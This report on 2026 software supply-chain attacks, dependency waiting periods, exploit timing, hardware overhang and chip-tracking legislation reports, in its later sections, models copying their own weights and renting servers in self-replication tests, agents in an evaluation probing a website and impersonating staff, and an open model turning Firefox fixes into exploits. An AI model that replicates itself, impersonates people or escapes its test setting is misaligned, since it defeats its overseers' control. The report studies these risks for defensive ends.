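Most of the malicious updates discovered in 2026 were available for minutes or hours. PyPI took 31 minutes to block the first bad version of Microsoft's agent-framework and about eight to remove the second, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). LiteLLM's October release stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes and in the company's Docker images for 154, according to Help Net Security. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a window of about 45 minutes for LiteLLM's March releases, but the window must have been longer if PyPI is right that the first report arrived 79 minutes after upload.

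| Release | Exposure window | Would a seven-day wait have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | Under 6 minutes to detection | Yes |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes to detection | Yes |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 for the second version | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Probably more than 79 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 104 minutes on PyPI, 154 as Docker images | Yes, if the wait also covered Docker images |
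| axios, March 2026 | A few hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |

A malicious release can do a lot of harm even if it is available only briefly. LiteLLM's October release had about 49,000 downloads before PyPI blocked it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which cites the security company Wiz. At agent-framework's usual rate of 287 downloads an hour, its two bad versions would have had fewer than 200. A researcher reported the LiteLLM release after 26 minutes, so it was available for three times as long after the report as before it. Faster blocking would have protected users who did not wait to install.

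The best measurement comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026. In each attack, someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. None of those 40 stayed online longer than 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as seven. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

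This sample of attacks comes from public write-ups, which favour attacks that people caught and explained. Santos-Grueiro's larger set of 4,229 malicious npm package versions, taken from GitHub's security advisory database, gives a less favourable result. An advisory appeared within a day for 76% of the versions, within a week for 83% and within a month for 90%. A seven-day wait would probably have kept out somewhat more than 83%, because npm often removes a malicious version before anyone publishes the advisory. In a much smaller count, the software engineer William Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks had windows of opportunity of under a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*).

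None of these counts includes attacks that are still undiscovered. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders in the networks it investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Those figures cover all kinds of break-ins, not just malicious updates, but they suggest that a week is far too short to detect a careful spy.

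### How waiting periods work in practice

The tools that fetch dependencies can enforce a wait automatically. Renovate, which proposes dependency updates to developers, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, which could break projects that had already adopted it. GitHub's Dependabot, which does the same job as Renovate, added one in July 2025 to defend against attacks. By February 2026 the standard installers for Python and JavaScript, pip and npm, had one too, according to a list Willison compiled.

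Few projects used the feature at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 had ever set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, although the study's last month followed the attacks on LiteLLM and axios. Most projects that kept the waiting period chose one general delay, usually seven days, and fewer than 10% used the separate settings for different kinds of update. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool.

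So people seem to adopt the wait that a tool suggests, and the tool's default matters more than the options it offers. Willison notes that since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a routine version update. That default has probably protected more projects than a year of voluntary adoption did.

A waiting period can also fail to delay anything. One project in Tanaka and colleagues' sample wrote "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", so its four-day wait had no effect. The JavaScript installer pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro points out that it will install a release less than a day old if no older one fits. Users have to set the period themselves to make the wait strict.

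Attackers can also move an existing version label to malicious code, as they did in the attack on the security scanner Trivy. A tool that judged a release by the age of its label would have accepted the malicious code at once. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* treats this as a different problem from the attacks on axios and LiteLLM. PyPI now blocks a similar attack, Willison reports, by rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old, so nobody can add malware to a version that has already passed everyone's waiting period.

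Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a release's age is a weak proxy for trust, and that companies should instead examine which releases deserve trust, which Sonatype sells tools for doing. The point is correct in principle, but Santos-Grueiro tested one such alternative and it did worse than waiting. An optional pnpm policy makes the installer refuse a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package had. It would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, while a one-day wait would have kept out 36.

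The policy also blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had published a genuine security fix by hand. The two methods still work well together, because the policy flagged all five releases that could have outlasted a one-day wait.

### How soon attackers exploit a known flaw

Security companies' figures for the speed of exploitation differ by months, mainly because the companies count different flaws.

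Mandiant found that in 2018, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. The average fell to one day before the patch in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For the average to be negative, attackers must have exploited many of the flaws before customers had a fix to install. In October 2026, for example, attackers used three unknown flaws to break into fully patched Ivanti network appliances, as Help Net Security's *Week in review* describes. Once a fix for such a flaw comes out, waiting to install it is especially dangerous because the attacks are already under way.

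According to Rapid7, another security company, 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In its annual report, Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The median time between the publication of such a flaw and its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.

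VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, finds that exploitation is much slower. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation was 80 days, compared with 120 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck counts every flaw whose exploitation first comes to light in the period, including flaws that are years old, which raise the median. About 23% of the flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The share was 23.6% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), so it has not risen steadily.

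The figures conflict less than they seem to. When attackers exploit a new and serious flaw, they often start within days, so a seven-day wait would be too long. But they exploit very few flaws, and Rapid7's 146 exploited flaws were only 0.8% of the serious ones disclosed that year. A uniform waiting period is therefore harmless for most security fixes but dangerous for a few, and a company has to know which fixes it can't safely delay.

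Public lists of exploited flaws help organizations decide which updates to install at once. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA added four flaws in products from Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay to its list in October 2026, it gave federal agencies three days to deal with them. An agency that waited seven days before installing any update would have missed the deadline. But a flaw is listed only after someone has exploited it, so the lists come too late for the first victims.

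### How many flaws need fixing

The public CVE system, which numbers known security flaws, published 57,883 records in the first eight months of 2026, about 240 a day. In the same period, catalogues listed 674 flaws as newly known to be exploited. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks both counts, warns against dividing one by the other, since the number of records has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

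By VulnCheck's count, AI helped find 1,061 flaws, and attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Among all flaws, the number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, concludes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. His data end before Microsoft's record October update, which included a fix for a flaw that attackers were already using. Attackers have also had less time to exploit the most recently discovered flaws.

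There is no reliable public count of reported but unfixed software flaws, and a detailed list would be useful to attackers. The nearest figures come from Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses its models to find software flaws. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The difference suggests that many more fixes may be on the way, but it is not a count of unpatched flaws, because some findings may be duplicates or mistakes and a publisher can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number.

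A finished patch also has to be installed on the machines that need it. In the first week of September 2026, sensors that imitate vulnerable computers recorded attackers still trying to exploit a 2017 flaw in the testing tool PHPUnit. Such attempts take almost no effort, so they aren't a measure of how many machines remain unpatched, but attackers would have little reason to keep making them if every machine were patched.

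### A rule for each extra day

A company can decide one day at a time. It should wait another day as long as the expected loss it avoids, from bad releases that others expose during that day, is greater than the expected loss from attackers exploiting unpatched flaws during the same day:

p × h × L > q × V

Here p is the chance that the release is malicious, h is the share of malicious releases that others expose that day, and L is the loss from installing one. On the right side, q is the chance that attackers that day use a flaw on the company's own machines that the update would have closed, and V is the resulting loss. The left side includes only releases exposed during the extra day, because waiting one more day makes no difference to a back door that stays hidden for months.

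The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one release in 100,000 is malicious and that a break-in costs $1 million, whether it comes through a malicious update or an unpatched flaw. For an ordinary library update that fixes no known flaw, the daily chance that attackers exploit a flaw the update happens to close is one in 50 million. For an urgent fix to a server on the open internet, the daily chance is one in 1,000.

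| Day of waiting | Bad releases exposed that day | Expected loss avoided | Cost of waiting: library update | Cost of waiting: urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | $8.50 | $0.02 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 5% | $0.50 | $0.02 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 5% | $0.50 | $0.02 | $1,000 |
| Each of days 4 to 7 | 0.5% | $0.05 | $0.02 | $1,000 |
| Each later day | 0.1% | $0.01 | $0.02 | $1,000 |

The company should wait seven days before installing the library update, because waiting an eighth day would add more risk than it removes. It should install the urgent fix at once, because waiting a day would add over 100 times as much risk as it removes.

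The result for the library update depends heavily on the guesses. If the daily chance of exploitation were one in 10 million, the cost of waiting would be $0.10 a day and the company should stop waiting after three days. The result for the urgent fix depends on them much less. Waiting would make sense only if more than about one such release in 850 were malicious, or if the company could greatly reduce the danger another way, such as by disconnecting the server until it had tested the fix.

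The left side can also include updates that are merely faulty, which other customers usually discover quickly. insanitybit (2025) objects in *On dependency cooldowns* that waiting also delays ordinary bug fixes. The harm from that delay belongs on the right side and may outweigh the security risk if the current version crashes every day. Another weakness is that the rule covers only the next day. If scanners usually needed three days to recognise a bad release, the first day alone would not seem worth the wait, and the company would have to compare the totals for the whole period.

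A participant in the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* pointed out that exempting security fixes from the wait gives attackers a reason to describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A company can reduce this risk by skipping the wait only when someone other than the publisher confirms the flaw, as CISA does in its list of exploited flaws. Willison likewise recommends watching GitHub's advisory database. Someone who steals a publishing key can write anything in the release notes, but needs more than that key to add a false entry to a list that others maintain.

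### Whether waiting works if everyone waits

If people discover a bad release only by installing it, those who install it early protect those who wait. If everyone waited seven days, that protection would disappear, because the discovery would also come seven days later.

The cases from 2026 mostly count against this objection. The attackers published all the malicious TanStack versions between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). IT-Administrator's *Hunderte npm- und PyPI-Pakete mit Malware infiziert* reports that the security company Socket's AI scanner flagged each of them in under six minutes. Security researchers also found the Tensorlake, agent-framework and October LiteLLM releases within about half an hour. Companies like Socket examine new releases to sell the results, so they would still do it if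 every customer waited to install. The real publisher may also notice that someone has used its account, whether or not anyone has downloaded the release.

The objection fits three other cases better. Users of the software, not scanners, discovered the March LiteLLM release and the back doors in XZ Utils and SolarWinds. Scanners might still have caught the March LiteLLM release within a week, because it stole passwords as openly as the later ones did, but they are less likely to have caught the other two. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* concedes that tools like its own scanner, GuardDog, recognise a malicious package only if someone has already written a rule for the signs it shows.

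So if everyone waited a week, the wait would still stop the conspicuous thefts that make up most known attacks. It would do little against well-hidden back doors, which already go unnoticed for more than seven days. Even then, people would be no worse protected against the release itself than if they had all installed it at once, because the same people would notice the same symptoms a week later. The added drawback would be a week's delay in ordinary repairs.

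Attackers may adapt by making their code lie dormant for longer than the usual wait, as the SolarWinds back door could. But an attacker who wants to steal passwords within minutes would then have to leave the code in public for weeks, giving scanners that read code, rather than watch what it does, more time to find it.

Companies can also keep installing updates early on some machines without putting anyone's data at risk. A large company could install each release immediately on isolated machines that hold no real passwords, watch for unusual behaviour, and wait before updating everything else. This resembles a publisher's staged rollout, except that the customer controls the timing.

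### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates most software and connected devices sold in the EU, entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents applies from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

From the 2027 date, manufacturers must fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must issue these updates separately from new features. This makes the rule above easier to follow, because a customer can install the fix at once and delay the new features.

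The act also makes prompt installation the default for many consumer products. Where appropriate, a product must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out, and the user must be able to postpone them. Most consumers will probably never refuse an update. The act's preamble excludes products for professional networks from the automatic-update requirement, especially in industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations.

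A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation of a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code into a product, so a commercial publisher would have to report a hijacked release pipeline.

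These deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so they would not have shortened the nine months in which SolarWinds was unaware of its back door. Volunteers who earn nothing from their software, including many open-source maintainers, have no such duties. But a company that builds a volunteer's component into its own product must take due care that the component does not make the product insecure.

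## What faster hardware adds to the risk

Everything described so far could happen on slow computers. Faster hardware adds to the risk if it lets AI write code more quickly, lets ordinary machines run capable models, or builds up computing power that a later software advance could use immediately.

### How fast a model can write

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 1,000 tokens a second and ten tokens a line, one model writes 360,000 lines of code an hour. Checking its output as it appears would take 900 people, each reading 400 lines an hour, which is the upper end of the usual recommended pace for code review.

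The assumed speed is close to what the fastest models achieve. In July 2026, *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Mercury 2 fastest at 939 tokens a second and HyperNova 60B second at 436. The company did not rank either among the most capable models.

AI companies claim similar speeds for stronger models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens a second for a smaller version of its coding model, running on chips made by Cerebras. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports "up to 750" tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. OpenAI first offered the model at that speed to selected customers.

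| Model or project | Tokens a second | Lines an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1,000 | 360,000 | 900 |
| Mercury 2, measured | 939 | about 338,000 | 845 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, seller's maximum | 750 | 270,000 | 675 |
| HyperNova 60B, measured | 436 | about 157,000 | 392 |
| One agent in the Bun port, at the peak | Unknown | about 1,200 | 3 |

The last row comes from actual work by Sumner's agents, which produced about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. If all 64 were running then, each averaged about 1,200 lines an hour. Agents spend much of their time reading files, waiting for the compiler and correcting one another, so a chip that doubles their writing speed won't double the code they deliver.

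Writing speed also stopped being the main limit on how much code reaches customers some time ago. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer had 44.3 pull requests in April 2026. If each had the median length of 61 lines, Mercury 2 could write that developer's code for the month in about half a minute. The number of changes the company will merge matters much more.

Faster chips speed up checking too. At ten tokens a line, the 392 million lines in the AI stack that Cesarano and Monperrus studied come to about 3.9 billion tokens. A model that read only as fast as Mercury 2 writes would read them in 48 days, and 100 copies would need half a day. Models usually read much faster than they write. People would need at least 540 years of work for the same code. But extra speed doesn't help a model catch a fault it doesn't recognise, and it doesn't help people judge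 the model's reports any faster.

Faster hardware matters most when nobody has to approve the result. An attacker can try thousands of versions of a back door without asking anyone, while a defender's repair still has to pass tests, go through a release process and wait for each customer's update schedule.

### What ordinary machines can run

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. The provider of a closed model can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account, but nobody has these controls over a person running a downloaded copy.

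Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, released that July, scored 53 on a general index of ability, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

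Whether a model fits on a graphics card usually depends on the card's memory. A model with 35 billion parameters (its weights) takes up about 17.5 gigabytes if each weight is compressed to four bits, and the RTX 5090, the card in Epoch's example, has 32 gigabytes. Newer models of this size are considerably better than older ones. In a table published in May 2026, Epoch AI gives Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, a score of 144.9 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model of August 2025, scored 144.7. Both scores have a margin of error of several points, and a compressed copy of Qwen may do worse than the hosted version that Epoch scored.

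Larger open-weight models need a server but not a data centre. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 118 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. That fits in the memory of a few data-centre chips.

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models.

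Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the four-month gap nearly eight months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) rate open models more highly in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Even eight months is less time than many organisations take to replace a vulnerable system.

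Firefox is open source, so its developers may publish the code for a security fix before users receive it in a release. Epoch AI reports that the AI model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Even users who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed. Because the model's weights are public, no provider could have stopped someone from using it this way.

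A malicious update could also bring a model with it, though a 17-gigabyte download would be hard to hide. The malware could more easily use a model already on the machine, or reach one over the internet with stolen credentials, as the attacker who took Amazon cloud keys through LiteLLM seems to have considered. Using a remote model doesn't require a fast machine. Local hardware matters because malware that runs a model on it doesn't depend on a provider, who could notice and cut off access.

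Running a model locally also has advantages for oversight. A company that keeps its own copy of the weights decides when to change versions and can return to the old one. But the developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Hardware overhang

How many copies of a model the world could run at once depends on a simple ratio:

copies = installed computing power ÷ computing power per copy

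If a new method halves the computing power each copy of an AI model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies without a new factory or data centre. The improvement may be only a change to the serving software or a new set of weights, and either can reach a whole fleet through an ordinary update. Reviewers would have good reason to welcome the update because it would make the service cheaper.

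Suppose one copy of a capable agent needs the power of one H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI describes an Amazon site in New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, as having roughly the power of 700,000 H100s, so it could run about 700,000 copies. If the power needed per copy fell to a ninth, the site could run about 6.3 million, and if it fell to a nine-hundredth, about 630 million.

Those two factors are the ends of Epoch's range. Epoch found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This range is too wide to predict much. It also measures cost, which can fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, neither of which lets an existing chip run more copies. The gains also apply to a level of ability that models have already reached, and the newest models may need more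 computing power per copy than the ones they replace.

Comparing two Qwen models gives a rough idea of what better software and training can do. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out seven months after Qwen3-235B and has about a seventh of the parameters. It scored 144.9 to the older model's 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error. If the scores reflect real ability, a company could fit nearly seven copies of the newer model into the memory that one copy of the older model occupied. However, memory is only part of the cost of running a model, and one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend.

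Newer hardware separately raises the number of agents the world can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while the world's raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Epoch's measure of capacity accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which often limit an agent more than arithmetic does. By these figures, each unit of raw computing power supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. This gain came from the mix of chips, so it doesn't let existing machines run more copies, but anyone who counts only arithmetic will underestimate how many agents the world can run.

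A direct measurement would be better than any of these. Artificial Analysis has begun to provide one with AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Artificial Analysis reports the result in agents per megawatt, so an outsider who knew that figure and a site's power supply could estimate how many agents the site could run.

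Training also creates an overhang, because building a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. If training lasted 100 days, the chips performed about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so one with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. The same chips could therefore generate about 290 million tokens a second, enough for 2.9 million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. The length of training and the size of the model are guesses, and chips work less efficiently when they generate text. If they were ten times less efficient, the cluster could still run 290,000 copies on the day training ended.

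Anyone who wanted to use all of this power at once may not be able to. Data-centre chips are rarely idle because demand for them exceeds supply, so an efficiency gain there would first go to customers who are already waiting. To run a sudden surge of copies for some other purpose, the owner would have to turn those customers away, or an intruder would have to take over the machines without the owner noticing. Gaming computers sit idle much more of the time, but they belong to millions of people and would need a shared update channel to be used together.

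### Whether overhang is a reason to race

Some people who worry about AI conclude from this that developers should advance as quickly as possible. They argue that if the best models always need nearly all the world's computing power, no single discovery could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of powerful copies, so change would come in smaller steps and people would have time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in 2023.

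Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that AI ability may rise sharply after a threshold, as ability did between chimpanzees and humans. A model that took up a large share of the world's computing power might then design better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster copies could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much energy as a large light bulb.

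They also point out that racing doesn't prevent the overhang left by training. If developers need a huge cluster to train a model, they can use it to run copies of the model as soon as training ends. And they doubt that anyone would learn how to align AI with its designers' intentions from a rapid series of stronger models, because nobody is close to knowing how and the research takes time.

Finally, they note that Altman later built far more computing hardware, which they take as proof that his argument was an excuse. His conduct is evidence about his sincerity, but the argument could still be right. The growth in hardware is stronger evidence against it, because racing keeps the overhang small only if software uses up computing power faster than companies install it, and installed computing power grew 2.6 times in a year. The calculation for Grok 4 supports the point about training, but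 the comparison with chimpanzees is an analogy, and a reader who expects AI to improve steadily has little reason to accept it.

The case for gradual change is stronger for software infrastructure than for the goals of AI systems. PyPI and GitHub tightened their rules after harmful but limited attacks, and they might have done less without those attacks. This is a reason to want problems to appear while they are still small, but not to build stronger models as fast as possible, since registries need time between attacks to make repairs. People who fear a sudden jump could also try to reduce the overhang directly by slowing hardware growth instead of speeding up software.

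### Securing the infrastructure first

A different response is to make computers hard to attack before advanced AI spreads. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that a world safe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, must already be safe from cyberattack. Even if the first AGI is perfectly contained, they write, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and someone will build another and release it. The released AGI will be good at finding flaws in other systems, and only the rules those systems enforce will limit it. A system can't enforce its rules if an attacker controls the software underneath.

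Security is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because an AI with legitimate access to a hospital's records could still misuse them on a perfectly secure computer.

According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the techniques they need since the 1960s and 1970s. The main one is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or network connection only if it has received an unforgeable permission for that item. A library that formats dates would no longer share all its application's rights. It would have no permission to read passwords or contact the internet, so a malicious release would have little to steal and no way to send it. LiteLLM would have been harder to contain because it needs both keys and network access to work.

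These techniques are old, but nobody has rebuilt the world's software on them, which Peterson and colleagues blame more on economics than on ignorance. Companies have built a multi-trillion-dollar collection of software on foundations that can't be made secure, and replacing the foundations means rewriting the software. A young company also gains little from unusual security, because attackers prefer bigger targets, customers want features, and new employees already know the standard methods. By the time the company is large enough to attract serious attacks, it has the resources to manage its weaknesses without removing them.

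The paper sums this up by calling the world not yet "hostile enough". Even a major breach might not help. Peterson and colleagues expect that frightened organisations would respond by putting more effort into recognised best practices that don't work, because an emergency is a bad time to experiment.

They propose letting the new system grow inside the old one until it is good enough to take over, as personal computers did beside mainframes. They compare this to earthquake codes, which require owners to strengthen unsafe buildings when they renovate them, not to demolish them all at once. Their examples include running Linux on top of the verified kernel seL4, and CHERI, a processor design that enforces such permissions in hardware. In 2017, industry had not widely adopted any of the projects they list.

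They expected attackers to combine machine learning with program analysis and find unknown flaws while in contact with a target, before AGI arrived. That prediction has held up well. AI systems now find unknown flaws in large numbers, and in the Firefox result a public model wrote the exploits. They also claimed that existing systems would not survive such attacks, which has not come true so far. By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploited new flaws at about the same rate in the first half of 2026 as before.

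AI has also weakened one cause of the delay, the cost of rewriting and verifying software. Judging by the Bun port and the xv6 proof, that cost may now be lower than Peterson and colleagues could have assumed. The other causes remain, because somebody still has to persuade customers to switch and staff to learn unfamiliar methods. The rewritten software would also add to the large amount of code that people haven't read.

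### What still holds capable AI back

The cost of the best AI systems is a reason to doubt that they would spread suddenly. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion and its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts. It also finds that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A data centre that Huawei uses in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Few organisations can build at this scale. Governments can also locate such large data centres, and the owners can turn off the power.

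Training a frontier model and serving it to millions of customers require large clusters, but running one copy takes much less hardware, so someone who stole the weights might need only a much smaller cluster to use them. The cost of large clusters therefore makes it hard for outsiders to train a frontier model but does little to stop a thief from running a stolen one.

The best models are also less able to work alone than their benchmark scores suggest. In November 2026, Epoch gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Models that can't reliably finish ordinary office work may also struggle to keep a hidden operation going for months. But an attack doesn't require the consistency an employer expects, because an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

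Self-replication tests examine part of this risk directly by checking whether a model can copy itself to another machine and keep running there. In late 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had given each model access to its own weights and told it to replicate, and nobody tried to stop it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute divided the problem into separate tasks. The best models at the time could rent servers and copy weights out of a poorly protected system, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

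Both tests took place in settings that the researchers controlled, so they show that the technical steps are possible, but not that a copy would survive people trying to remove it. The models are also old by now, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models would do. Test settings also do not always stay controlled. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are one example. Epoch AI reports a second from October 2026, when agents in another company's evaluation probed its website and impersonated staff, although they reached no private data.

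### Chip firmware as a control point

Almost all advanced AI runs on chips from a few makers, and each chip runs firmware that its maker supplies. A government or a manufacturer could use that firmware to locate the chips or stop them. This would extend oversight to machines whose owners don't cooperate.

The US Chip Security Act deals only with where AI chips are located. Its sponsors want to stop smugglers from diverting them to China. The House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or location checks that use a trusted "landmark" server and secure software or firmware.

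In such a check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer near the server to answer in its place. The check is therefore only as trustworthy as the firmware and hardware that guard the key.

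Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, has objected directly and through its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association. The association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also called the known diversion of chips "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

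The claim that the bill's requirements are infeasible is now much weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what it requires. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia already sells Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can identify which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the US that rent out AI chips to adopt the software, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

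The objection about hackers is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that such checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The risk depends largely on the design. A monitoring program with wide access is riskier than a component that can only sign a timed reply, which gives an intruder little to exploit. Attackers used such a monitoring program to breach SolarWinds' customers.

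The bill has come close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had added it and two other measures on chip exports to its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed them. Support grew after a criminal investigation into suspected smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill, Eastland reports. The defence bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

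The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported chips or checking inventories. The committee's March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to do so. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler with enough warning could move the evidence. The department could avoid this problem by choosing location checks. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that these would also be the cheapest option.

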